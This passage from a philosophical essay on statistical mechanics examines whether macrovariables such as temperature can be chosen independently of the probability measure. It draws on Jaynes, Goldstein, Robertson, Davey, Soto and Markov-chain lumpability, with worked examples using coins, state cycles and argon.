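The two experimenters can use the same measure. The second experimenter's starting macrostate requires each atom to be in its own half of the container, so its phase-space volume is smaller than that of the first experimenter's macrostate by a factor of 2 for each of the 1.2 × 10²⁴ atoms. Multiplying the number of atoms by k ln 2 gives the 11.5 joules per kelvin. The experimenters disagree only because they partition phase space differently, and neither is mistaken about which experiments they can perform.

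In Jaynes's approach, the experimenter first chooses the macrovariables. Jaynes then applies rule G, taking the maximum-entropy distribution for their known values. This is not circular because he doesn't use that distribution to argue that the variables were natural.

Goldstein and colleagues reject what they call subjective entropy, which identifies thermodynamic entropy with the spread of an observer's beliefs over microstates, and they count Jaynes among its defenders. One of their objections is that it gives wrong values. Suppose an isolated room contains a battery-powered heater, and we think it equally likely that the heater is on or off. After ten minutes the room's entropy is either a low value S₁ or a high value S₃. The entropy of our beliefs is (S₁ + S₃)/2 + k ln 2, which is not the room's entropy in either case.

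They also point out that heat flowed from hot to cold before there were humans, so beliefs can't explain the flow. The entropy of a belief depends only on how widely it is spread over microstates, regardless of what those microstates are like. With four coins, a uniform distribution over the four microstates with three heads has an entropy of k ln 4. So does a uniform distribution over HHHH, TTTT, HHTT and THTH, which have nothing obvious in common.

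These are good objections to identifying entropy with belief, but they don't affect the argon argument. That argument relies on what the experimenters can control, and it would work equally well for two machines, one with the membranes and one without. The heater isn't a counterexample either, since an experimenter who includes the air temperature among the macrovariables will get S₁ or S₃ as appropriate. Goldstein and colleagues concede that entropy depends partly on human nature, because we have some freedom in deciding which microstates look the same.

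### Objective answers to chosen questions

According to Goldstein and colleagues, the philosopher of physics David Wallace used that concession to object that Boltzmann's entropy is subjective too, since different physicists may choose different macrovariables and round them differently. They reply that the entropy is an objective answer to a question that happens to interest humans. The distance between two towns is likewise objective, even though people choose which towns to measure between.

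The reply rebuts the charge that Boltzmann's entropy is a matter of opinion, but it doesn't make one partition better than another. Jaynes's two experimenters each ask a question with an objective answer, and the answers differ by 11.5 joules per kelvin. Having many particles doesn't settle the choice, just as it didn't with the coins. The argon already has 10²⁴ atoms, and adding more would increase the difference in proportion.

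They take their macrovariables from human interests and their measure from mechanics, so neither is derived from the other. They avoid the circle by abandoning rule F, which means they can no longer claim that the measure shows the macrovariables to be natural.

Chen raises a related problem about the boundaries of macrostates. The Past Hypothesis seems to need a definite set of starting microstates, but words like "temperature" and "density" don't settle exactly which microstates belong, and moving the boundary slightly would make no detectable difference. An exact boundary would therefore be arbitrary in a way that an exact value of the gravitational constant is not. Chen concludes that if the Past Hypothesis is a fundamental law, at least one fundamental law is vague. He also proposes a quantum version in which an exactly specified initial state replaces the vague set.

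Goldstein and colleagues show how to define classical macrostates without sharp boundaries. They replace each macrostate ν with a function γ_ν(x), the degree to which the microstate x belongs to ν, and require the degrees for each x to add up to 1 across all macrostates. The entropy of a fuzzy macrostate is the entropy of γ_ν after rescaling it to a probability distribution. Suppose a microstate of four coins belongs to "heads-leaning" to a degree equal to its fraction of heads, and to "tails-leaning" to a degree equal to its fraction of tails. HHHT is then three-quarters heads-leaning. The entropy of heads-leaning is 2.62k, which lies between the 2.08k of a sharp cell containing half the microstates and the 2.77k of all sixteen.

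Fuzzy macrostates bring the two choices closer together, because each fuzzy macrostate, once rescaled, is a probability distribution. Goldstein and colleagues give the example of the standard equilibrium distribution, with one fuzzy macrostate for each temperature. Someone who adopts this family chooses a macrovariable and a set of distributions in a single step. The two match only because they are the same object, so the match is no evidence that temperature is a natural macrovariable. Making macrostates fuzzy also doesn't settle which variables to choose, since one can just as easily define a fuzzy version of "the first coin is heads".

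### Robertson's defence by closure

Robertson wants a justification that depends on the physics of the system, not on our instruments or interests. She starts from what she calls the Zwanzig–Zeh–Wallace framework, named after David Wallace and the physicists Robert Zwanzig and H. Dieter Zeh. The framework derives irreversible equations from reversible mechanics in three stages.

The first stage replaces the single microstate with a probability distribution ρ over phase space. The laws of mechanics determine how ρ changes, and its entropy, −k∫ρ ln ρ, stays constant. Gibbs compared this to a drop of ink in water. The ink stretches into ever finer threads without changing its volume, while the water seems to turn evenly blue.

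The second stage chooses a projection P, a rule that keeps some features of ρ and discards the rest:

ρ_r = Pρ and ρ_ir = ρ − Pρ

Here ρ_r is the "relevant" part and ρ_ir the "irrelevant" part. Gibbs's projection replaces ρ within each cell with its average over that cell. Another projection keeps only the probabilities for a single particle's position and momentum and discards all correlations between particles. Physicists use a projection like this to derive the Boltzmann equation, which describes how a dilute gas approaches equilibrium.

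Rewriting the laws of motion in terms of the two parts, with the process starting at time 0, gives

dρ_r(t)/dt = J ρ_ir(0) + ∫₀ᵗ K(t′) ρ_r(t − t′) dt′

J and K are operators that depend on the dynamics and on P. The equation is exact and still reversible. The first term lets discarded details of the starting distribution affect the relevant part later. The second makes the relevant part's rate of change depend on its whole history.

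The third stage removes both complications. The initial state assumption sets ρ_ir(0) to zero, which eliminates the first term. The Markovian approximation assumes that K fades to nothing within a short relaxation time, during which ρ_r barely changes, so that the history no longer matters. What remains is

dρ_r/dt ≈ D ρ_r

where D is the integral of K over all later times. This equation closes on ρ_r, meaning that one can predict the relevant part from its present value alone. If P only destroys information, the entropy of ρ_r never decreases. The equations for radioactive decay and for diffusion in dilute gases have this form.

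According to Robertson, closure justifies the choice of P. She gives the example of summarising the people of Cambridge by their centre of mass. The summary is of little use if the only way to predict tomorrow's centre of mass is to follow every individual and average again. Any projection leads to the exact equation above, but only some lead to a closed equation. Which ones do depends on the system, so on this view we discover good macrovariables, and we are no freer in choosing them than elsewhere in physics.

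She uses the same idea to answer critics who call coarse-grained irreversibility an illusion. They argue that entropy rises only because the physicist keeps throwing information away. Wallace calls ρ forwards compatible with P if evolving ρ under the exact laws and applying P only once, at the end, gives the same result as applying P after every short step. For such a ρ, the entropy of the relevant part rises either way, so the repeated projection can't be the cause. The condition fails in spin-echo experiments, where the discarded correlations later produce a signal.

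Projecting repeatedly while running the laws backwards would give an equation in which entropy increases towards the past. Robertson says that physicists exclude this equation by hand, and she doesn't claim to derive the direction of time. The projections that work have little in common and take ingenuity to find, and she doesn't claim that closure provides a method for finding them.

### Where the projected distribution depends on the variables

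Several quantities in this defence already depend on the projection P, so it does not derive the variables from the dynamics alone, as it seems to. The relevant distribution ρ_r is defined as Pρ, and the entropy that rises is the entropy of Pρ. With a different projection, a different quantity would rise, or none would.

The assumption about the initial state introduces a stronger dependence. If ρ_ir(0) is zero, then ρ(0) = Pρ(0), so projection leaves the starting distribution unchanged. For Gibbs's projection, this requires the starting distribution to be uniform within each cell. The partition therefore helps determine the measure, as in rule G, and the physicist then uses that measure to show that the partition yields a closed equation. Closure serves here as a version of rule F, so the two rules form a loop.

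Whether the circularity is vicious depends on whether every projection passes its own test, and a small example shows that some fail. A system cycles through four microstates, a, b, c and d, moving to the next at each step and returning from d to a. Its microstates can be partitioned into {a, b} and {c, d}, or into {a, c} and {b, d}. In each case, the initial distribution is uniform over the first cell, so the initial state assumption holds exactly. The table gives the probability that the system is in the first cell.

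| Step | {a, b}, projecting once at the end | {a, b}, projecting after every step | {a, c}, either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With the first partition, the two methods disagree from the second step. After one step the system is in b or c, but the projection discards the fact that it can't be in a or d. With the second partition the methods always agree, because each cell moves as a whole onto the other. The circularity is therefore not vicious, since requiring the methods to agree rules out some partitions even when the recipe for the starting distribution is the same.

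Closure excludes many partitions, but it can still leave a choice between several. In the example, the partition with all four microstates in one cell also closes, trivially, and so does the partition with each microstate in its own cell. Robertson also requires irreversible behaviour, which none of these partitions shows and which a system this small can produce only for a step or two.

Wallace has proposed a starting condition that doesn't mention P. He requires the initial distribution to be simple, meaning that one can write it as a short formula without describing it as the later state of some other distribution. A gas confined to one corner meets this condition, but the same gas an hour later does not, because its distribution has stretched into fine threads that can be described compactly only by giving their history. If this condition works, one measure can be used to test many projections,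 and the circular dependence becomes a one-way derivation. The condition may still depend somewhat on the choice of variables, because the length of a formula depends on the vocabulary used to write it, and physicists write theirs in terms of positions, momenta and energies.

The timing of the condition also matters. A distribution that starts out simple doesn't stay simple, so one can impose the condition only once. Physicists usually impose it at the start of an experiment, but the same reasoning then implies that entropy was higher before the experiment began. To avoid this, Wallace imposes it at the beginning of the universe. Robertson expects the two options to make no dramatic difference to predictions as long as the Markovian approximation holds.

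Exact closure has the further advantage that part of the second law follows from the partition and the Liouville measure alone, without any probability distribution. Goldstein and colleagues consider the ideal case in which the dynamics carry every microstate of one macrostate into the next macrostate in a sequence. Mechanics preserves this measure of phase-space volume, so each macrostate must be at least as large as the one before it, and Boltzmann's entropy can't fall.

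Robertson admits that human interests still play a role, since closure doesn't determine which closed descriptions people will find useful. A creature small enough to handle single molecules might not regard the second law as an obvious regularity. We may also miss some closed descriptions because we can't measure their variables. But she argues that this is true of science in general, and so isn't a particular fault of statistical mechanics.

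### Macrostates fixed by physical interaction

The philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker keep the observer but treat it as another physical system. In *How macrostates come about?*, Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó make this idea precise. They start with an observer O, which may be a person or an instrument, and a system S. Physical conditions allow only some combinations of the microstates of O and S, and these combinations make up the accessible region. If a thermometer has been sitting in a gas, for example, most combinations of mercury level and molecular speeds are impossible.

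Suppose we can partition O's microstates and S's microstates into cells so that, within the accessible region, O is in a given cell exactly when S is in the corresponding cell. S's cells are then its macrostates relative to O. We can find the finest possible macrostates by moving through the accessible region, changing only O's microstate or only S's at each step. Combinations that we can reach from each other in this way form a group, and each group gives one macrostate of S.

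Different observers may produce different macrostates. Suppose a system has three microstates, and one instrument can't distinguish the first from the second while another can't distinguish the second from the third. The first instrument gives the partition {1, 2} and {3}, the second gives {1} and {2, 3}, and the only partition they share is the trivial one. Two instruments can even agree perfectly and provide no information about the system, if every microstate is compatible with every reading they share. So agreement between observers, the weaker kind of objectivity, doesn't guarantee that their readings correspond to a macrostate. But if one of two perfectly correlated instruments tracks the system, the other does too, and they have a partition in common. Gömöri and colleagues suggest that this explains why mercury and alcohol thermometers agree.

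This account defines the partition first, without using probabilities, so it is not circular. But nothing guarantees that the macrostates will be useful. Hemmo and Shenker call it a contingent fact about human beings that the sets of microstates we can distinguish overlap with the sets that obey thermodynamic laws. Gömöri and colleagues imagine a world in which gases obey the same laws as in our world but no physical process responds to temperature. Temperature would still appear in the laws there, but it would not define macrostates in this sense.

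The definition is also fragile, because a single accessible combination of a high mercury level with a cold gas connects two cells and merges them into one. Real thermometers fluctuate and have errors, so applying the definition strictly might leave only the trivial partition. Gömöri and colleagues allow for weaker versions, in which the observer's state supports a statistical inference about the system's state. But such an inference requires a probability distribution over the combined microstates. The derivation still runs in one direction if that distribution comes from the physics of the interaction, but it becomes circular again if the distribution was obtained by assuming a uniform spread within macrostates of the gas.

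### Equilibrium as the macrostate where a system spends its time

Boltzmann's followers define equilibrium as the macrostate with the largest volume. Frigg points out in his survey that this definition doesn't show that systems actually evolve to that macrostate. The usual argument is that the largest macrostate corresponds to the distribution Boltzmann derived by counting, but his derivation assumes that molecules don't interact. Particles that attract each other by gravity seem to be a counterexample, since an evenly spread cloud collapses into a clump that appears to occupy less phase-space volume. The example is not conclusive, because the particles speed up as they fall and so spread out in momentum.

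In *Rethinking Boltzmannian Equilibrium* (2015), Charlotte Werndl and Frigg define equilibrium by how much time a system spends in a macrostate instead of by the macrostate's size. The equilibrium macrostate is the one in which the system spends most of its time in the long run, for almost all starting microstates. In one version, "most" means more than a threshold of at least one half, and in another it means more than in any other macrostate. Werndl and Frigg then prove that an equilibrium macrostate in this sense is also large, given a measure that the dynamics leave unchanged.

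Dustin Lazarovici objected in 2019 that this use of "Boltzmann equilibrium" invites confusion. In Boltzmann's account, equilibrium takes up nearly all of the available phase-space volume. A macrostate that takes up 60% would satisfy the new definition with a threshold of one half, although the system would be outside it 40% of the time. Averages would also be misleading. A macrovariable that is 0 in that macrostate and 1 elsewhere has a phase-space average of 0.4, a value it never takes. When one macrostate takes up nearly all of the volume, as in ordinary gases, it is the equilibrium under both definitions.

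The new definition doesn't help us choose macrovariables, because it takes a partition as given. Suppose that at each step somebody picks one of 100 coins at random and tosses it. If we group the microstates by whether the number of heads is between 40 and 60, the coins spend about 96% of their time inside that range, so it is the equilibrium macrostate. If we group them by whether the first coin is heads, the coins spend half their time in each cell, so there is no equilibrium macrostate. Both results are correct, and neither is a reason to prefer one partition to the other.

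Goldstein and colleagues mention a similar case, a standard model of a magnet at moderate temperatures with no external field. Two macrostates of equal volume dominate, one with most of the spins pointing up and the other with most pointing down, so neither takes up more than half of the volume. If one records only how strongly the spins are aligned and ignores their direction, the two merge into a single dominant macrostate. Werndl and Frigg's definition isn't circular, because it requires an invariant measure and a partition and derives equilibrium from both. But whether the magnet has an equilibrium macrostate still depends on which variable somebody chose to record.

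## Whether the probability measure can be fixed before the macrovariables

The obvious way to break the circle is to choose the measure first and never revise it. If μ came from mechanics, rule F would determine the macrovariables and rule G would not be needed. This works only if the laws of motion single out one measure and F can derive useful macrovariables from it. The usual candidate is the Liouville measure.

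### Why the dynamics preserve volume

Hamilton's equations give the rate of change of each position q and momentum p in terms of the energy, written as a function H:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The volume of a small region of phase space grows at a relative rate equal to the sum of the region's stretching rates in each direction. For each pair of q and p, the rates add up to ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q, which is zero because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. Any stretching along q is therefore offset by contraction along p, and the volume stays constant.

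Free particles of mass 1 with positions between 0 and 1 and momenta between 1 and 2 fill a square of area 1 in phase space. After 3 units of time, the faster particles have moved ahead, and the square has become a slanted strip that runs from position 3 to position 7, still with area 1. If friction made each particle lose momentum at a rate γp, the area would shrink by a factor of e^(−γt).

Invariance is a reasonable thing to ask of a measure, since a distribution that kept changing couldn't describe equilibrium. But the Liouville measure is not the only one that has it. Take any non-negative function f of conserved quantities and define

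μ_f(A) = ∫_A f(x) dx

As the set A moves, its volume and the value of f at each moving point stay the same, so μ_f(A) does not change. Choosing f = e^(−E/kT) gives the canonical distribution for a system at temperature T. Choosing f to be 1 for a narrow range of energies and 0 elsewhere gives the microcanonical distribution, which is uniform over that range.

Some invariant measures are plainly wrong for a gas. Boltzmann's unsuccessful attempt to count equal steps of energy amounts to multiplying the Liouville measure by 1/√E for each molecule. If the molecules never collide, as his derivation assumed, each one keeps its energy and this measure is invariant. In that case, invariance can't distinguish the right measure from the wrong one. When molecules collide, they exchange energy, and the wrong measure is no longer invariant.

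### Ergodicity and the energy surface

Ergodicity would remove the remaining freedom to choose a measure. A system is ergodic if its phase space can't be divided into two regions of non-zero volume that trajectories never cross between. Every conserved quantity is then constant, except perhaps on a set of zero volume, so multiplying the Liouville measure by a conserved quantity gives the same probability measure after normalization.

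If a system with four microstates cycles from a to b to c to d and back to a, an invariant measure must give all four the same weight. If a and b only alternate with each other, and likewise c and d, equal weights are still invariant, but so are weights of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05.

Even for an ergodic system, the uniform measure is unique only under a condition. Kevin Davey's *Justification in Statistical Mechanics* (2006) describes it as the only stationary measure that gives probability 0 to sets of measure 0. Hard spheres in a rectangular box, for example, can all move parallel to one wall and never collide, and there are invariant distributions over such motions alone. The condition rules these distributions out because the motions occupy no volume, but it then depends on volume, the measure we were trying to justify. Davey also accepts the criticism that nobody has shown that realistic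 systems satisfy ergodic assumptions, and that some evidence suggests they don't.

An isolated system with more than one possible energy is never ergodic on its whole phase space, because energy is conserved and each trajectory stays on the surface where H has its starting value. Physicists therefore apply ergodicity to one energy surface at a time, or to a thin shell around it. Chen lists this shell, the set of microstates with energies between E and E + δE, just before the measure. Energy is a macrovariable, so at least one macrovariable precedes the measure.

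The uniform distribution on an energy shell is defined using energy, which the laws of motion identify as conserved without any probabilities and whether or not anyone is interested in it. This dependence on energy is therefore not the circularity that critics complain about, but it limits what the distribution can show. Someone who uses the distribution to argue that energy or temperature is a natural variable has already assumed energy in defining the shell. The argument would be more informative about a variable that played no part in that definition.

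Energy may also not be the only quantity to hold fixed. Two gases in insulated halves of a container conserve their energies separately, so an invariant measure on the surface of constant total energy can put nearly all its weight on states where the energy is split very unequally between them. If the barrier conducts heat, the separate energies are not conserved and that measure is no longer invariant. A gas in a perfectly round, smooth container conserves angular momentum as well as energy, and some laboratory systems conserve many more quantities. In each case the physicist has to know the conserved quantities before ergodicity can pick out a measure.

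### How much choice is harmless

A unique measure may be more than anyone needs. Suppose two measures never differ by more than a factor of c, so that for every set A

μ₁(A)/c ≤ μ₂(A) ≤ c μ₁(A)

If an exceptional set, such as the microstates from which a gas fails to spread out, has measure ε under μ₁, it has measure at most cε under μ₂. The Boltzmann entropies of any macrostate under the two measures differ by at most k ln c.

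With c = 10⁶ and ε = 10⁻²⁰, the exceptional set has measure at most 10⁻¹⁴ under the second measure, so it is negligible under both. The entropies differ by at most 14k, which is undetectable when they are around 10²³k.

For large systems, c can be far greater than a million. Goldstein and colleagues estimate that the microstates outside equilibrium make up a fraction of about 10^(−aN) of an energy shell, where N is the number of particles and a is a positive constant. If a were only 0.001 and N were 10²³, that fraction would be 10^(−10²⁰). If two measures differed by a factor of 10^(10¹⁹), non-equilibrium states would still be negligible under both, and the entropies they give would differ by about 2 × 10¹⁹k, or 0.02% of 10²³k.

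Chen's Typicality Postulate uses this kind of tolerance. It requires only that the universe's first microstate be typical of its macrostate, and Chen treats volume as a simple representative of a vague collection of measures that agree on what is typical. The bound is one way to specify which measures could belong to such a collection.

The bound does not help when the ratio between two measures grows exponentially with the number of particles, as it does for the biased coins. The probability of all heads is 1.8ⁿ times as high for n coins biased to 0.9 as for n fair coins, or about 3 × 10²⁵ times as high for 100 coins. The chance of at least 80 heads in 100 is less than one in a billion for fair coins and more than 99.9% for the biased ones. Outcomes that are typical under either measure are therefore very improbable under the other. Maximum-entropy distributions with different averages typically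 differ in this way, so the choice of which average to impose usually matters.

The same test applies to the invariant measures above. Multiplying the Liouville measure by e^(−E/kT) changes weights enormously across phase space, but inside a shell of width δE the weights vary by a factor of at most e^(δE/kT). The entropies of macrostates within the shell then shift by at most δE/T, which is small compared with the entropy of the gas if the shell is narrow. The unequal split between two insulated gases is different, because the split can vary widely while the total energy stays fixed. The choice of invariant measure then determines whether the two gases typically have the same temperature.

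### Why uniform volume is not enough for natural abstractions

Arguments about natural abstractions are supposed to explain why different observers would single out trees or books as well as temperature, so a measure that only secures agreement on equilibrium is not enough. The Liouville measure on an energy shell gives almost all its weight to equilibrium, at least for systems like ordinary gases. It gives negligible weight to arrangements of matter that include organisms and artefacts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites David Lavis's warning that equilibrium does not necessarily dominate in every system, but a lack of dominance wouldn't make organisms common.

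Two copies of a short text are each stored as 1,000 bits in different buildings. In our world, the text is a natural latent between them. Under the counting measure on 2,000 bits, however, the two strings are independent and match with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. F therefore returns a constant, as it did for four independent bits. That output is correct for the counting measure, but the measure does not account for the printers and readers who make texts match.

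Conditioning on the world as it looks now, with its books and buildings, doesn't repair this, because it already requires a macrostate and gets the past wrong. For a dilute gas of hard spheres, Oscar Lanford proved in the 1970s that most microstates in a macrostate follow Boltzmann's equation for a short time. Goldstein and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies backwards in time, so for most of those microstates, entropy was also higher a moment earlier.

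Davey discusses the philosopher David Albert's example of a 50-year-old photograph of a grandmother. If we spread probability uniformly over the present macrostate of a small part of the universe, the image is far more likely to be a random fluctuation than the result of someone photographing her. The photograph would then not be evidence about her. This measure would undermine natural latents for everyday objects, because those latents rely on common causes in the past.

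The standard remedy is to condition on the low-entropy start of the universe. Goldstein and colleagues cite Penrose's estimate that the starting macrostate is smaller than the equilibrium macrostate by a factor of ten raised to a power with more than a hundred digits. Conditioning on such a small region changes the measure by more than the bound allows. It also reintroduces a macrostate, and therefore rule G.

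How much this matters depends on how the rival descriptions of the start differ. Suppose one proposed starting region lies inside another and has a millionth of its volume. Any set of histories with probability 10⁻²⁰ under the larger region has probability at most 10⁻¹⁴ under the smaller one, so these histories remain very improbable when the region shrinks. They may not remain improbable when the region grows, because the larger region may contain extra microstates that behave differently. If the two descriptions use different variables, their regions may hardly overlap, and histories typical of one may not be typical of the other.

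Conditioning on the start would be viciously circular only if the starting macrostate already contained the variables that F was supposed to discover. Chen mentions Penrose's proposal that the Weyl curvature, a measure of spacetime curvature, was zero at the beginning. That condition doesn't involve trees or books, so if F applied to the resulting probability measure returned variables suitable for describing them, the derivation would run from one set of macrovariables to a different set and could support the second. But Chen also allows the starting macrostate to specify temperature, pressure and density, and recovering temperature from that macrostate would be much less impressive.

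### Davey's argument that no rule justifies the measure

Davey doubts that a macrostate can justify any measure. He uses the term "Probability Principle" for any rule of the form "if we know that a system is in macrostate M, we are justified in using the measure μ_M", with some recipe for obtaining μ_M from M. Such a principle is rule G plus the claim that we are justified in using the measure it gives. One recipe spreads probability uniformly over M. Another keeps only the microstates in M that are compatible with a particular early universe and spreads the probability over those.

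Davey's counterexample is a glass box of gas in equilibrium. A scientist says that ten minutes ago the gas was also in equilibrium, and that he then either left it alone or forced it into a specific macrostate that takes ten minutes to relax. He used a random procedure that gave the first option a probability α, but he won't reveal α or how he chose it. Let N be the set of present microstates that evolved from the disturbed macrostate. Any measure over the gas's present microstates gives N some probability, and so implies a value for α. Since we have no grounds for believing any particular value, Davey concludes that we have no grounds for the measure either, whichever method produced it.

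The uniform measure does particularly badly here. Suppose that disturbing the gas means pushing 10²³ molecules into the left half of the box and releasing them. By Liouville's theorem, N has the same volume as the macrostate its microstates came from, which is roughly 2^(−10²³) of the total volume. The uniform measure therefore implies that the scientist almost certainly left the gas alone, even if he always disturbs it.

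Davey also denies that low entropy implies low probability. He imagines a country whose government orders citizens to keep every glass of water half full of ice. A glass with ice in it has lower entropy than the same glass after the ice melts, but in that country it is more probable. For Davey, the right measure depends on how a system reached its present state, and we need inductive evidence about that. Adding the system's known macroscopic history doesn't justify the rule, because the same doubt arises about its microstate when somebody isolated it.

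In *The Justification of Probability Measures in Statistical Mechanics* (2008), the published version, Davey calls the standard justification of the second law "unhelpful at best and wrong at worst". Elay Shech (2013), in *On Gases in Boxes*, replies that Davey's argument commits him to a more radical scepticism than he intends and demands too much of justification in the physical sciences. The story of the box shows how the scepticism could spread. If the scientist had a third option, preparing one of the rare microstates from which the gas will collapse into a corner, and the probability of this were again unknown, then by the same reasoning we couldn't say that the gas will probably stay spread out. Yet Davey thinks we have good inductive grounds for expecting it to.

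*A Justification of the Probabilistic Explanation of the Entropy Principle* (2022) objects that Davey's counterexamples misrepresent the entropy principle and conflate different meanings of "probability". It defends using the uniform measure once we have specified what needs explaining and the relevant class of systems. The ice example seems vulnerable to this objection, because the second law concerns isolated systems, and glasses that citizens keep refilling with ice aren't isolated. How often glasses contain ice is a separate question from how an undisturbed glass will behave.

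With only the two original options, every value of α gives practically the same prediction for the gas's future pressure. Different values give different probabilities for the past, however, and that can change what F returns. Suppose the scientist recorded his choice in a notebook. If α is 0.5, the notebook and the gas's microstate share 1 bit of information, and the choice is a natural latent between them. If α is 0.99, they share 0.08 bits. An observer who can measure only the gas's pressure and temperature finds no shared information in either case. This observer can therefore ignore α, but only because the instrument was chosen first.

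### Probabilities with and without macrovariables

If a macrostate can't justify a measure, the principle of indifference might. It recommends equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any possibility. This requires no macrovariables, but it does require a choice of coordinates. If a particle's speed is equally likely to be anything up to some maximum, the chance that it is below half the maximum is 0.5. If the particle's kinetic energy is equally likely to be anything up to the corresponding maximum, that chance is 0.25. Davey also objects that having no reason to prefer another measure is not a reason to adopt the uniform one.

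Albert has suggested that the probabilities come from physical law. In the Ghirardi–Rimini–Weber theory, a modification of quantum mechanics, wave functions collapse at random with chances that the laws specify. Jenann Ismael, in *Do statistical mechanical probabilities need quantum shuffling?*, describes Albert's proposal that these chances would generate the microcanonical distribution without anyone first choosing macrovariables. But the proposal depends on a speculative theory, and the low-entropy start would remain a separate assumption.

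The best-system account holds that objective probabilities are those in the summary of the world's history that best combines simplicity, informativeness and fit to events. Such a summary needs a macrovariable if it includes the low-entropy start. Claus Beisbart has argued that no formulation of statistical mechanics is clearly the best by these standards. Dardashti, Glynn and colleagues (2014), in *Unsharp Humean chances in statistical physics*, respond by proposing probabilities without exact values. This inexactness would be harmless if the competing measures stayed within a moderate factor of one another.

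Other accounts require probability distributions to match only for the quantities that experimenters measure. Myrvold (2024), in *On the Relation of the Laws of Thermodynamics to Statistical Mechanics*, derives probabilistic versions of the thermodynamic laws using only a few macrovariables, chiefly energy and its transfer between systems. The ordinary laws are recovered when the probability distribution of each relevant quantity is concentrated near its average. Two distributions that concentrate energy transfers around the same values then support the same laws, even if they differ in other ways. This makes the choice of measure less important, but it relies on macrovariables chosen in advance.

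The mathematics of mixing has the same feature. A system is mixing if, for any two fixed sets M and Q,

μ(M_t ∩ Q) → μ(M) μ(Q) as t grows

Here M_t is the set that M has evolved into after time t, and the whole phase space has measure 1. A distribution that starts uniform over M, or over some other set of non-zero volume, will eventually give Q a probability close to μ(Q), provided Q stays fixed. M_t changes as the system evolves, and the distribution that started in M gives it probability 1 at every time t.

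The strings of binary digits from the discussion of chaos illustrate this. Suppose the string encodes a number between 0 and 1, and the probability density is proportional to the number. The leading digit is 1 with probability 0.75. After the system deletes one digit, the new leading digit is 1 with probability 0.625, and after ten deletions the probability is 0.5002. An observer who reads only leading digits soon cannot distinguish this distribution from a uniform one. In a reversible system, though, the deleted digits are still stored somewhere, and the first of them is still 1 with probability 0.75.

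## When the dynamics alone picks out a partition

Unlike a probability measure, the laws of motion describe how one microstate changes into another, and they might favour some partitions over others even without a measure. Soto's argument that no partition is special in itself helps show what the dynamics can add.

### A shuffled universe

Soto imagines watching a universe with unfamiliar laws that looks like noise to us, with nothing resembling gases, molecules or living cells. He suggests that we may be looking for the wrong partitions. We find pressure interesting because it is related to things we already track, such as temperature or whether the people in a room survive. People are macroscopic patterns too, and the partition that defines them shares a lot of information with pressure, which is why we notice pressure easily and why it can kill us. Observers made of other patterns might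 find many regularities in the noisy universe. We could also make our own universe look like noise by shuffling the positions in space, which would leave the molecules in place but make them unrecognisable.

The argument works for a measure on states that have no other structure. For example, suppose the 16 states of four coins have equal weight and we ignore the fact that they describe coins. Reshuffling the states leaves this measure unchanged, and some reshuffling turns any partition into any other with the same cell sizes, so a rule that uses only the measure can't single out one of these partitions. The number of heads produces cells of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 states, and 12,612,600 partitions have those cell sizes, all with the same Boltzmann entropies. The information that the number of heads shares with the first coin, 0.22 bits, doesn't distinguish it either, because each of the other partitions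 shares 0.22 bits with some reshuffled version of the first coin.

Dynamics break this tie. Suppose that at each step somebody picks one of the four coins at random and tosses it. If k coins show heads, the number of heads rises with probability (4 − k)/8 and falls with probability k/8, whichever coins they are. The current number of heads is therefore enough to determine the probabilities for the next number. Of the 12.6 million partitions with the same cell sizes, only eight have this property, in which the current cell determines the probabilities for the next cell. Each of the eight counts how many coins match some fixed pattern, such as HHHH or HTHT. There are 16 patterns, but a pattern and its opposite give the same partition. No other partition works, because states that share a cell must be the same minimum number of tosses away from any cell that contains a single state. Choosing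 one single-state cell therefore determines the rest of the partition.

If each toss lands heads with probability 0.9, only the number of heads still works as a macrovariable. The number of coins matching HTHT no longer works, because tossing a mismatched coin again corrects it with probability 0.9 where the pattern has heads but only 0.1 where it has tails. Here the coins' physical properties single out one partition from 12.6 million, without anyone first choosing to count heads.

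Soto's shuffling doesn't undo this if it applies to the dynamics as well as the states. In the cycle from a to b to c to d and back to a, we could partition the states into {a, c} and {b, d}, and the current cell determined the next one. If we swap the names b and c, the cycle runs from a to c to b to d and back to a, and we write the same partition as {a, b} and {c, d}. Shuffling may hide a regularity from people looking for familiar shapes, but a calculation that tests every partition will find it whatever the states are called.

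Soto also asks whether every random-looking universe might contain as many patterns as ours. Universes differ in this respect if we count only partitions that follow laws of their own. A cycle of five states has 52 partitions, and only two follow such laws: the one with a single cell and the one with every state in its own cell. A cycle of six states has 203 partitions, and four follow such laws.

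The stronger claim would hold if the partition could change over time. If the cells move with the dynamics, so that {a, b} becomes {b, c} at the next step, then for every partition of a reversible system, the current cell determines the next one exactly. But locating the cells then requires working out how the microstates move. The dynamics can exclude partitions only if we require the partition to stay fixed.

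### Strong and weak lumpability

The coin-tossing system is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for its next state depend only on its present state. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell introduced the idea of a lumpable chain in 1963, as *Coalescence in Markov chains* (2025) recounts. Let P(x → y) be the probability of moving from microstate x to microstate y in one step. A partition is strongly lumpable if, for every pair of cells A and B, the total

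Σ P(x → y), summed over all y in B,

is the same for every x in A. The present cell then suffices to predict the next, whichever microstate in the cell the system occupies. Robertson's closure criterion asks for something similar, though only approximately.

We can check this condition without a distribution over microstates, by comparing the transition probabilities of states in the same cell. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, illustrate it with the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model selects one of n molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities don't depend on which molecules are in each chamber, so the partition that groups microstates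 by z is strongly lumpable however the gas starts out.

Now suppose that microstates 1 and 2 share a cell, and that the system leaves the cell with probability 0.1 from state 1 and 0.5 from state 2. The cell has no exit probability of its own. If the two states are equally likely, the exit probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14. In general,

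P(A → B) = Σ μ(x | A) P(x → y), summed over x in A and y in B,

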